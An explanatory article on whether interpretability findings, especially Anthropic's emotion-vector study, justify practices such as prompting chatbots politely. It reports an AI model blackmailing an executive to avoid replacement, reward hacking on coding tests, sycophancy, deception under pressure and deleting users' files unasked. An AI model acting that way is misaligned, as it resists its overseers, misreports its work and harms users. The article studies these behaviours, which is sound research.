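# How findings about the insides of AI models are used to justify untested practices

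## What an internal finding is, and what it must show to support a practice

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial intelligence model between its input and its output. The developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, design its training procedure but do not write its inner workings. These take shape as training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and interpretability researchers try to understand them afterwards. People use some of the findings to justify wording prompts in a particular way, installing a monitor, changing how a model learns or releasing it to the public. For example, people have cited the discovery of emotion vectors inside a chatbot as a reason to write to chatbots kindly, much as teachers once cited brain research for classroom methods that it did not support.

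An *internal finding* is a result about a model's activations, features, neurons or circuits, rather than its outputs. A *practice* is something people do with a model because they expect a benefit. An *outcome test* compares results with and without the practice, in conditions like those of its use. An *unvalidated practice* is one that has not passed such a test for the benefit its supporters claim. People often go from an internal finding to a practice without examining that step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested".

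### Activations, probes and other objects of study

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activations*. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A list of numbers is also a *vector*, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, so researchers talk about directions in that space. For example, the activations for the last token of a person's name lie towards one end of a particular direction for people born in the 1920s and towards the other end for people born in the 1980s.

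A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes could then detect the 2024 trigger almost perfectly from the activations alone.

*Steering* means changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the usual way to make the vector, which is to record the activations on two contrasting sets of texts, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. Such a vector can make a chat model refuse requests or stop refusing them.

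A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to break activations into many candidate features, few of them active at once. One feature might switch on wherever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A *circuit* is a group of components that produce a behaviour together. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, which use the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Given the sequence ABABA, these heads find an earlier A, retrieve the letter that followed it, and so help the model predict B.

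### What "mechanistic" came to mean

Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of articles on circuits in image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, the dominant method at the time. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction but don't show what the network does with them, and researchers had begun to doubt their reliability.

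The word "mechanism" implies a claim about causes. Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability should use the word in the same way, and that internal structure explains a model's behaviour only once someone has shown its effect on the outputs.

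"Mechanistic" gradually lost that meaning as researchers moved from images to language and their numbers grew. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the word came to cover any inspection of a model's internals, then the work of one particular community (many of whose members joined because they worried about AI risk), and finally all of interpretability. It became hard to defend the choice of which work counted as mechanistic. A popular 2022 guide by the researcher Neel Nanda included activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes) but excluded the paper it credited with the technique. By contrast, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing existed long before the label and now often falls under it.

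So the label is a poor guide to the evidence. Barez and colleagues offer two better criteria: the work must engage with a model's internals, and it must support its causal claims by intervening on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, then testing those hypotheses. One of its examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. This finding explains how the network reaches its answer. "Layer 20 contains a truth direction" sounds like the same kind of explanation, but it rests only on a correlation until someone intervenes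 on the direction. Barez and colleagues warn that even a successful intervention, one that changes a behaviour by acting on some internal part, is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Four links between a finding and a practice

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that tracks its uncertainty, and steering along it reduces confident wrong answers. Someone then advises users to begin every prompt with "Be careful, this question is hard." The advice may be good, but the finding supports it only if the direction really represents uncertainty and causes the drop in confident errors. The warning must also change the activations in the same way steering did, and users must be better off even after counting the correct answers that the model now hedges or withholds.

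Each of these is a separate claim. When evidence for one is missing, the argument usually relies on an unstated premise, called a *bridging assumption*.

| Link | Evidence it needs | Bridging assumption if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model has the representation | A probe or decomposition that works on fresh data and beats suitable controls | The pattern stands for the concept that researchers named it after |
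| Causation: the representation drives the behaviour | An intervention that shifts the output in the predicted way | Whatever a probe can read, the model uses |
| Transfer: the practice moves the representation as the experiment did | Measurements of the activations while people apply the practice | A prompt or a training change acts like an added vector |
| Net benefit: results in use are better | An outcome test that counts side effects | A shift in the laboratory is an improvement in the world |

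An argument can be unreliable even when each link in it is likely to hold. If each of the four links holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all four hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

Claims that a feature exists in a model are hard to assess partly because the word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes means an internal component, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes the thing in the world that the component represents, such as a bridge or a positive sentiment. A researcher who reports an "uncertainty feature" may have solid evidence that the direction exists but much weaker evidence that it represents uncertainty.

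The evidence on causation is better than usual, because several teams have looked for cases where probes mislead. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for birth year to 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", which Llama-2-7B completes with a digit for the decade. To test a probe's direction, they took two people born in different decades, for example the 1920s and the 1980s, and replaced the first person's activation along that direction with the second's. If the model used the direction, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the prediction hardly moved. The average squared error, measured against the second person's decade, was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction optimised for the intervention reduced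 it to 6.4. Yet the ordinary probe had by far the lowest error when predicting birth year from the activations, although some of that lead arose because the team scored its probes on the same prompts it had fitted them to.

They also worked out why this happens. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions, the weight that a probe gives to any one of them is

*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

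where cov is the covariance between birth year and the activations along that direction, σ² is the variance of those activations, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, λ is zero. A direction along which the activations barely vary then has almost nothing in the denominator, and a trace of chance covariance is enough to give it an enormous weight. The probe ends up pointing along directions that the model makes no use of.

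Activations can also affect a model's answer even when a probe recovers little from them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count shapes. In its middle layers, probes on the image patches containing objects recovered little about the count, but swapping those patches' activations between images could change the model's answer from one to two. In its final layers, probes on the same kind of patch recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations no longer changed the answer. The study used a single model and synthetic pictures, but that is enough to show that probing and swapping results cannot substitute for each other.

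Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar with truth, a concept people care more about. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, into features. The model was instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped its true-or-false answer in 13 to 27% of cases, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones, so the evidence is stronger for the ordering than for the size of the gap.

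Transfer, meaning whether a result obtained by adding a vector to a model's activations also holds when a user types a prompt, gets less attention, although many arguments for prompting rules depend on it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured a prompt's effect on the model's activations by computing the activations for the same response with and without the instruction, then subtracting. When an instruction told Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, the effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas common steering methods add the same vector at every token they modify.

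*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt exactly reproduces the internal state that steering creates. Prompts are countable, so the states they can produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector will nearly always lead to a state that is not one of them. This is less damaging to prompting rules than it sounds, because a prompt that produces a nearby state might work just as well in practice. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. Their experiments suggest that prompts don't come close, since the steered activations lay far from those that any ordinary token produced, but the models they tested had roughly a billion parameters or fewer.

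*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) makes the best opposing argument. It proves that, under stated conditions, changing the representation of one existing token can give an attention head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given it. The proof covers one head in one layer with the surrounding context fixed, and the paper doesn't claim equivalence for a whole model. Longer prompts were also generally harder to match. A vector can evidently have the same effect as a prompt in one attention head, but whether it does so throughout a model for a given instruction has to be measured each time.

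A monitor is a special case because it observes the model without changing it. Transfer then means that the probe works as well on live traffic as it did on the researchers' examples. Causation matters less, since a signal can warn of a behavior without causing it.

That leaves net benefit, which no experiment on internals can settle by itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with plain prompting on how well a model displayed a trait. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting. On imitating public figures, it scored 51.4 against 89.1. Net benefit also depends on how people apply the steering vector. Steering tends to reduce a model's general ability, but Zhu and Zhu found, across four models and five tasks, that steering over a short span at the start, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the control while preserving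 more of that ability. Both versions use the same vector and rest on the same internal finding, but their value to a user differs.

### Reasons found afterwards and predictions made beforehand

A *post hoc rationale* is a reason that someone gives for a practice after people have adopted it, and that played no part in testing the practice. Such a reason can be true, but it is weak evidence because a determined person can easily find one.

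In an invented example, 100 of 200 practices work, so a practice drawn at random has a 50% chance of working. A search of the model's internals finds a plausible story for 90 of the 100 practices that work and 80 of the 100 that do not. Someone who knows only that a practice has such a story should put its chance of working at 90/170, or about 53%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which is so close to one that finding a story is very weak evidence that the practice works. Failing to find a story would be more informative, because only 10 working practices and 20 that do not work lack one, which lowers the chance to a third.

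Whether 80% is too cynical depends on how much freedom the searcher has, and interpretability researchers have a lot. A sparse autoencoder can yield millions of features, and a researcher can choose the layer, the model, the steering strength and what to call the result. Barez and colleagues complain that people often validate interpretability methods by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing", which allows stories that support bad practices to survive.

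A prediction made beforehand removes much of that freedom, because it could turn out to be wrong. If such a prediction came true for 90% of the practices that work and 30% of those that do not, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a correct prediction would raise the same even chance to 75%.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted both the rule that opening and closing brackets are equal in number and the rule that they also nest properly. Training included no strings such as ))((, which satisfy only the first rule. The team looked for attention patterns that tracked nesting on ordinary strings, then checked each network's answers on the unfamiliar ones. Networks with those patterns usually followed the nesting rule, but disabling the relevant attention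 heads showed that some of them had been suppressing it. The patterns were still useful for monitoring, which requires only a correct prediction, but strengthening those heads to reinforce the rule could have the opposite effect. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial. For models at large, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for interpretability.

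### Batch normalisation: a sound practice with an unsound explanation

A practice can also stay in use after its explanation is no longer accepted. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks. It adds layers that rescale each activation to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across a small batch of training examples. Networks with these layers train faster and more stably, and within a few years most deep learning models had them by default.

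Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed an explanation for why batch normalisation worked. As the early layers of a network learn, the inputs to the later layers keep changing, which they called *internal covariate shift*. They argued that batch normalisation steadies those inputs and so speeds up learning. This explanation was intuitive and referred to things inside the network. Three years later, *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) described it as still the most widespread explanation, but also reported the objection that nobody had rigorously shown that reducing the shift caused the gains.

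Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). If batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs steady, making them unsteady again should undo the benefit. They took an image classifier with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalising layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every training step. This made the inputs to its layers less stable than those of a plain network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the same network without the noise, and much better than the plain one. The team also measured internal covariate shift by how much each layer's best next adjustment changed after the layers before it had updated. By this measure, batch normalisation often increased the shift.

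*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) argues that the technique makes the training error change more smoothly as the network's weights change. A direction that reduces the error then keeps reducing it for longer, so training can take bigger steps. The paper supports this explanation with measurements and a proof, and shows that other ways of normalising gave comparable gains even though they made the layers' inputs less steady. These findings did not affect the case for using batch normalisation, which the paper calls "indisputable", because that case had always rested on outcome tests comparing networks with and without it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) still recommends the technique, but says that its original motivation does not seem to be a valid explanation. It adds that the idea deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims made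 every year in machine learning.

The method's inventors proposed internal covariate shift together with the method, so strictly it was not a post hoc rationale. But as with a post hoc rationale, no test of the method had depended on it. Steering has even less theory behind it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* says it is unclear precisely why the technique works.

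A practice can also fail when the explanation behind it is sound. Tiwari and colleagues removed features from Gemma that did drive its answers, and someone might reasonably have hoped that this would make a deceptive model more truthful. In a run of 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", regardless of whether the statements were true. The model had been right 40% of the time before the removal, and its accuracy did not improve.

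## The emotion-vector study and the advice to be nice to chatbots

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of emotion vectors that people cite as a reason to be kind to chatbots. The study provides stronger evidence than most findings about the insides of models, because it shows that changing the model's emotion representations changes its behavior. But the advice does not follow from this result, and direct tests of polite and rude prompts have mostly found small effects.

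### How Anthropic extracted the vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid" and "worthless". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. For each one, they asked for 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion. They told the model not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, so the stories had to convey it through what people did, said and thought.

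The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged again over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. For desperation, that gives

*v*(desperate) = *a*(desperate) − *a*(all)

where *a*(desperate) is the average activation over the "desperate" stories and *a*(all) is the average over all 171 emotions. Finally, they removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, because variation along those directions probably had little to do with emotion. Each of the resulting *emotion vectors* can serve as a probe or steer the model.

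The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changed between prompts. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active just before the model's reply.

### What steering changed

In the first steering experiment, the team asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise means the model would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one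 it had previously been equally likely to choose.

In the blackmail experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's messages that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. Without steering, the snapshot used blackmail 22% of the time in the scenario they examined most closely. They then added emotion vectors at a strength of 0.05, or one-twentieth of the typical size of the activations at that layer. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering towards "calm" or away from "desperate" reduced it to zero.

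Steering with other emotions gave less consistent results. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model was so enraged in its reasoning that it told the whole company about the affair, which lost it its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning became confident and showed few moral reservations. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the team concluded that pleasant or unpleasant emotion alone does not drive the behaviour. One possible reason for the reduction is that blackmail takes planning, which steering in any of many directions may disrupt.

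The result most relevant to the advice concerns *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's tests without doing the task as intended. The team used seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by using a formula that works only for such lists.

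Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time under strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% under equally strong steering towards it. The paper calls this a fourteen-fold increase, but neither extreme is the model's normal state. Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect, with cheating falling from about 65% when the model was steered away from it to about 10% when steered towards it. On the adding-up task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time, and steering at 0.05 changed that to 100% or zero, depending on the direction. When the model was steered towards desperation, its transcripts could read as composed and methodical even when it cheated.

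Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with users who were wrong, while steering it away from these emotions made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely disagreed and suggested testing this by sealing a dated painting with a witness. When steered towards "loving", it told the user to stop fearing their gift.

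Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they expect many other representations to contribute to blackmail and cheating. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story. The team found no evidence that Claude carries a lasting mood in its activations. They also suspect that some quirks of the generated stories remain in the vectors.

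### From the study to the advice

The paper's recommendations are for developers. They include watching for spikes in emotion vectors while a model is in use, and choosing training texts in which people cope well with adversity. The researchers add that they are "highly uncertain about best practices". Neither the paper nor Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, advises users to be polite. The shorter account gives the 22% blackmail rate for a whole suite of scenarios, whereas the paper gives it for only one.

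The advice to users came from the press. Platformer, a technology newsletter, ran an article titled *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*, with the subheading "New research confirms that LLMs often perform better when you encourage them." The experiments had not compared encouraging prompts with any others. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the paper who leads the team at Anthropic, was more careful when quoted in the article. He said that "in my anecdotal experience" it can help to pump Claude models up a bit. He thought that coding agents often fail because they give up too early, and that encouragement makes them try harder. He also thought users should tell a model when it has made a mistake. The article's text was more cautious than its headline, and it included a warning that the results might not hold for other models.

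Programmers were already encouraging their coding agents before the study came out, as Platformer noted, so the vectors were an after-the-fact rationale for the habit.

monkfrom.earth's *Being Polite to Your AI Makes It Perform Better*, a blog post that draws on both the study and the Platformer article, dropped the caution. It presents its title as a fact that researchers have verified and says that Anthropic has now published the mechanism. Its main number is the rise in blackmail from 22% to 72%, which came from adding a vector and involved no polite prompt. The post then reasons that if negative states cause harmful behaviour, positive ones should prevent it, and that a user's tone can move the model from one to the other. That last step is the bridging assumption on which the whole argument depends, and the post offers no measurement to support it.

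### Where the argument breaks

The evidence that the vectors exist is good, but what they represent is less certain. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, and found much of the same evidence. The Tylenol test is harder to explain with static word vectors, since its wording hardly changes. Adding the vectors also changed how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, which is good evidence that they affect behavior, at least in that model.

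The argument fails because the effects of steering don't necessarily transfer to prompting. Typing "please" adds a word to the prompt, whereas steering adds the same vector to the model's activations throughout the task. Mishra and colleagues proved that a prompt will almost never reproduce a steered state exactly. It might come close enough, but someone would have to measure that. The emotion-vector study also contains some evidence that the model does not simply take on the user's tone. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply, and the two sets of measurements were barely correlated (*r* = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case, including one where the user complained that the last answer had been a waste of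 time.

When a user told Claude that it was basically perfect, the finished model showed less "jubilant" and more "brooding" activity than the same model before its training as an assistant, and it replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. In ordinary work, the "desperate" vector rose when the model had trouble with the task, such as failing tests or a shrinking token budget, which a polite prompt does not change.

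Less cheating does not necessarily mean better answers. The seven programming tasks had no honest solution, so a model that stopped cheating on them would pass fewer tests and produce no more correct programs. Users should want that result on an impossible task, but it does not measure how well the model does on possible ones. The increase in sycophancy would also count against any practice that did make a model calmer or more loving.

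### Tests of tone on the accuracy of answers

Several teams have compared prompts directly, without examining the insides of the model. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". They asked each question 100 times with each wording and counted how many questions the model got right every time, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times.

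Testing two models on three standards gives six comparisons between "please" and "I order you". In the only statistically significant one, GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 percentage points higher with "please" on the loosest standard. On the same standard, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with "I order you". The gap on individual questions could exceed 60 points, but it favoured "please" on some and "I order you" on others, and nobody could have predicted which.

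Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, extended the test to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They used 1,446 multiple-choice questions in six subjects and ran each one ten times. They wrote "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" in the very polite prompts and called the model a "poor creature" in the very rude ones. Rude prompts usually did slightly worse. But only four of the 54 comparisons within subjects were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In one of the four, GPT-4o mini did 2 points worse on philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. When the team pooled subjects into sciences and humanities, rudeness never lowered scores by more than 2 points.

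They wanted to check an earlier study by Dobariya and Kumar, in which GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. That study had 50 questions, so the gap is two questions. Kumar and Dobariya's larger 2026 study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used 570 questions, seven tones from sycophantic to threatening, and four models from OpenAI and Google, with ten runs of each. For every model, accuracy differed by less than 3 points between the best and worst tones. The rude prompt produced the highest accuracy for GPT-4o and the lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

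Tone had a larger effect on the length of the answers, which varied by up to 44% and affects what users pay. Three of the four models gave shorter answers to the rude prompt, but that prompt also told the model not to "give any extra text", which may have shortened the answers more than the insult did.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of emotion rather than manners. They placed a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, which they gave to Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On school mathematics problems, Llama scored 95.0% with no emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.1% with one. Paraphrasing the question lowered its score much more, to between 87.2% and 93.3%. Emotional sentences had larger effects on questions about social situations, but an emotion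 that raised one model's score could lower another's. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry" instead of "I am angry", made little further difference on medical questions.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for encouragement. Encouraging sentences written by people raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on factual questions from 91% to 93%. The study used no significance tests, and the same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. The paper's warning that positive prompts increase sycophancy is also less well supported than it sounds. Encouragement written by the model produced the more flattering reply in 61 to 73% of comparisons, depending on the subject, but encouragement written by people did so in only 39 to 53%, where 50% means no effect.

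When results are averaged over many questions, tone usually changes accuracy by about 3 points or less, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model and the subject. Tone can matter much more on a particular question, but a user can't know which tone will help. These tests used older models and short, self-contained questions, not the long programming sessions Lindsey had in mind.

### Tests of tone and pressure on cheating

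The study's most relevant finding was about cheating, so a fairer test of the advice would also measure cheating. The closest match is *Under Pressure* (2026), which gave programming tasks to Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, in eight emotional tones with 20 runs per tone. Language about taking shortcuts appeared in 11 of the 20 runs with a pressuring tone and none with a calm tone. The model actually cheated, by fitting its code to the visible tests, in three pressured runs and no calm ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only one of the calm runs passed all the visible tests, compared with ten of the runs with a tone that stressed approval, one of which passed by cheating.

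Results for larger models are mixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play puzzle games in which they could cheat. Some prompts simply told the model to win, others promised reward and punishment, and the harshest said the model's existence depended on winning. The threats barely changed the rate of cheating. But *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a set of software-development tasks, found that pressure in the prompt raised the rate of active deception from 50% to 68%, while passive deception stayed at about 65%.

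One finding about model internals suggests that a record of failure may matter more than a frightening sentence. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that activations representing a task as going badly drive reward hacking, and that they build up as failures accumulate. On this account, cheating is most likely late in a long run, and less likely as a reaction to any single prompt. A kind opening message would then come too early. The paper also reports that these activations have no causal effect when a model treats copying the reference answer as a legitimate solution.

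These experiments tested pressure, and none compared "please" with a neutral request. Removing pressure is different from adding courtesy. Telling the model not to cheat is also a strong alternative to kindness. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested this on hacking exercises. Without the instruction, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. A standard instruction cut the share to 14.7%, and a severe one to 5.9%. The share of exercises solved also rose, from 26.1% with no instruction to 36.0% with the standard one and 34.4% with the severe one. Cheating fell on average, but a few models cheated slightly more when told not to.

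### The opposite result in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic soon got a second steering result from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. An early version sometimes deleted users' files without asking. Researchers found that positive emotion vectors grew more active as the model approached a destructive action. Lindsey told Platformer that steering the model towards positive emotions made such actions more likely, and that when steered towards negative emotions it "was more likely to stop and think".

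Anthropic gives the details in the model's system card, where it reports its safety tests. According to *Section 4b*, a set of published notes on the card, positive vectors raised the rate of destructive actions by about 4%. Negative vectors lowered it by about 5 to 6%, as did vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism. These effects are much smaller than those on cheating in Sonnet 4.5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same notes, lists "peaceful" and "relaxed" among the positive vectors that made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Both are close in meaning to "calm", the vector that had made Sonnet 4.5 cheat less.

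The two results are compatible because they involve different models and different behaviours. Lindsey guesses that negative emotions go with caution and deliberation, which would help a model about to delete files. But an adviser could use the two results together to justify almost any recommendation.

| Advice to users | A steering result in favour | A steering result against |
|---|---|---|
| Be warm | "Happy" reduced blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 | "Happy" and "loving" increased its sycophancy |
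| Keep the model calm | "Calm" reduced cheating and blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 | "Peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive |
| Make it nervous | Removing "nervous" increased blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 | "Afraid" made Sonnet 4.5 harsher |
| Frustrate it | Negative vectors, including frustration, made Mythos Preview more careful | "Desperate" increased cheating and blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 |

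Platformer reconciled the two by concluding that models need encouragement and also "a little dose of anxiety". That may be right, but the article could have explained the opposite Mythos result equally well. Evidence that can be used to justify every row of the table is little help in choosing between them. The only advice these results could hardly support is to ignore tone altogether, yet the direct tests come close to supporting that advice for the accuracy of answers.

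### The best case for encouragement

The weak results on accuracy do not rule out a real benefit on other kinds of tasks. Lindsey's claim was about agents that stop trying, which a coding agent can do partway through a task but a model answering a multiple-choice question cannot. Zhao and colleagues note that larger effects might appear in longer conversations. They also found that tone carries some usable information. They trained a small program to choose an emotional sentence for each question, and it matched or beat the average result of the fixed emotions on all five benchmarks where they tried it. A person typing a prompt has no such program, but the result suggests that tone has some real effects even though the average effects are small.

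Encouragement may also work for reasons unrelated to emotion vectors. Platformer reports that Duncan Haldane, co-founder of a chip company, was using Gemini when it failed at a task, deleted its code and suggested that he try another chatbot. Haldane replied that it had done well so far and was "ok, even when things are hard", and Gemini finished the job. His message was kind, but it also told the model that its earlier work was acceptable and that he wanted it to continue. A flat "Your earlier approach was fine, please continue" might have worked just as well. People who write politely may also explain more of what they want, and the explanation could be what helps.

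The best support for encouraging a chatbot is the finding in *Breaking Bad* about accumulated failure. If a model is more likely to cheat when it represents a task as going badly, harsh criticism after each failed attempt might make cheating more likely. That would be a reason to correct the model without berating it, and to tell it that reporting a task as impossible is acceptable. Lindsey gave Platformer another reason to be polite, which is that treating anything cruelly is probably bad for the person doing it. This reason does not depend on findings about a model's internals.

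None of the experiments described here tested whether warmth itself helps. That would require giving agents on long tasks the same information in either a warm or a plain tone, then comparing how much of the work they finish honestly.

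## Why explanations that mention internal parts persuade

People cite emotion vectors as a reason to be kind to chatbots, and psychologists have studied a similar reaction to brain research since 2008. In what they call the *seductive allure effect*, people tend to rate an explanation of human behaviour more highly when it mentions the brain, even if the mention is irrelevant. Across dozens of experiments, the average effect is real but small, and it changes how satisfying an explanation feels more than whether people believe the conclusion.

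### Irrelevant neuroscience and bad explanations

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate how satisfying they found explanations of 18 psychological phenomena. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact, such as the capital of Connecticut, to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restated the finding: people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves.

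Each explanation also had a version with added neuroscience, which attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits that brain scans had linked to self-knowledge. The added neuroscience identifies roughly where in the brain something happens, but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the added neuroscience.

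The study became a favourite of people who already thought brain research got too much respect. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* called it a great paper but warned readers about "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew".

The explanations with neuroscience were longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations, so length could have explained the effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this with long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience also averaged 0.34, against 0.11 for those without. The two effects were independent, so length could not account for the preference for neuroscience. Quality mattered about three times as much as either, with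 averages of 0.58 for good explanations and −0.13 for bad ones.

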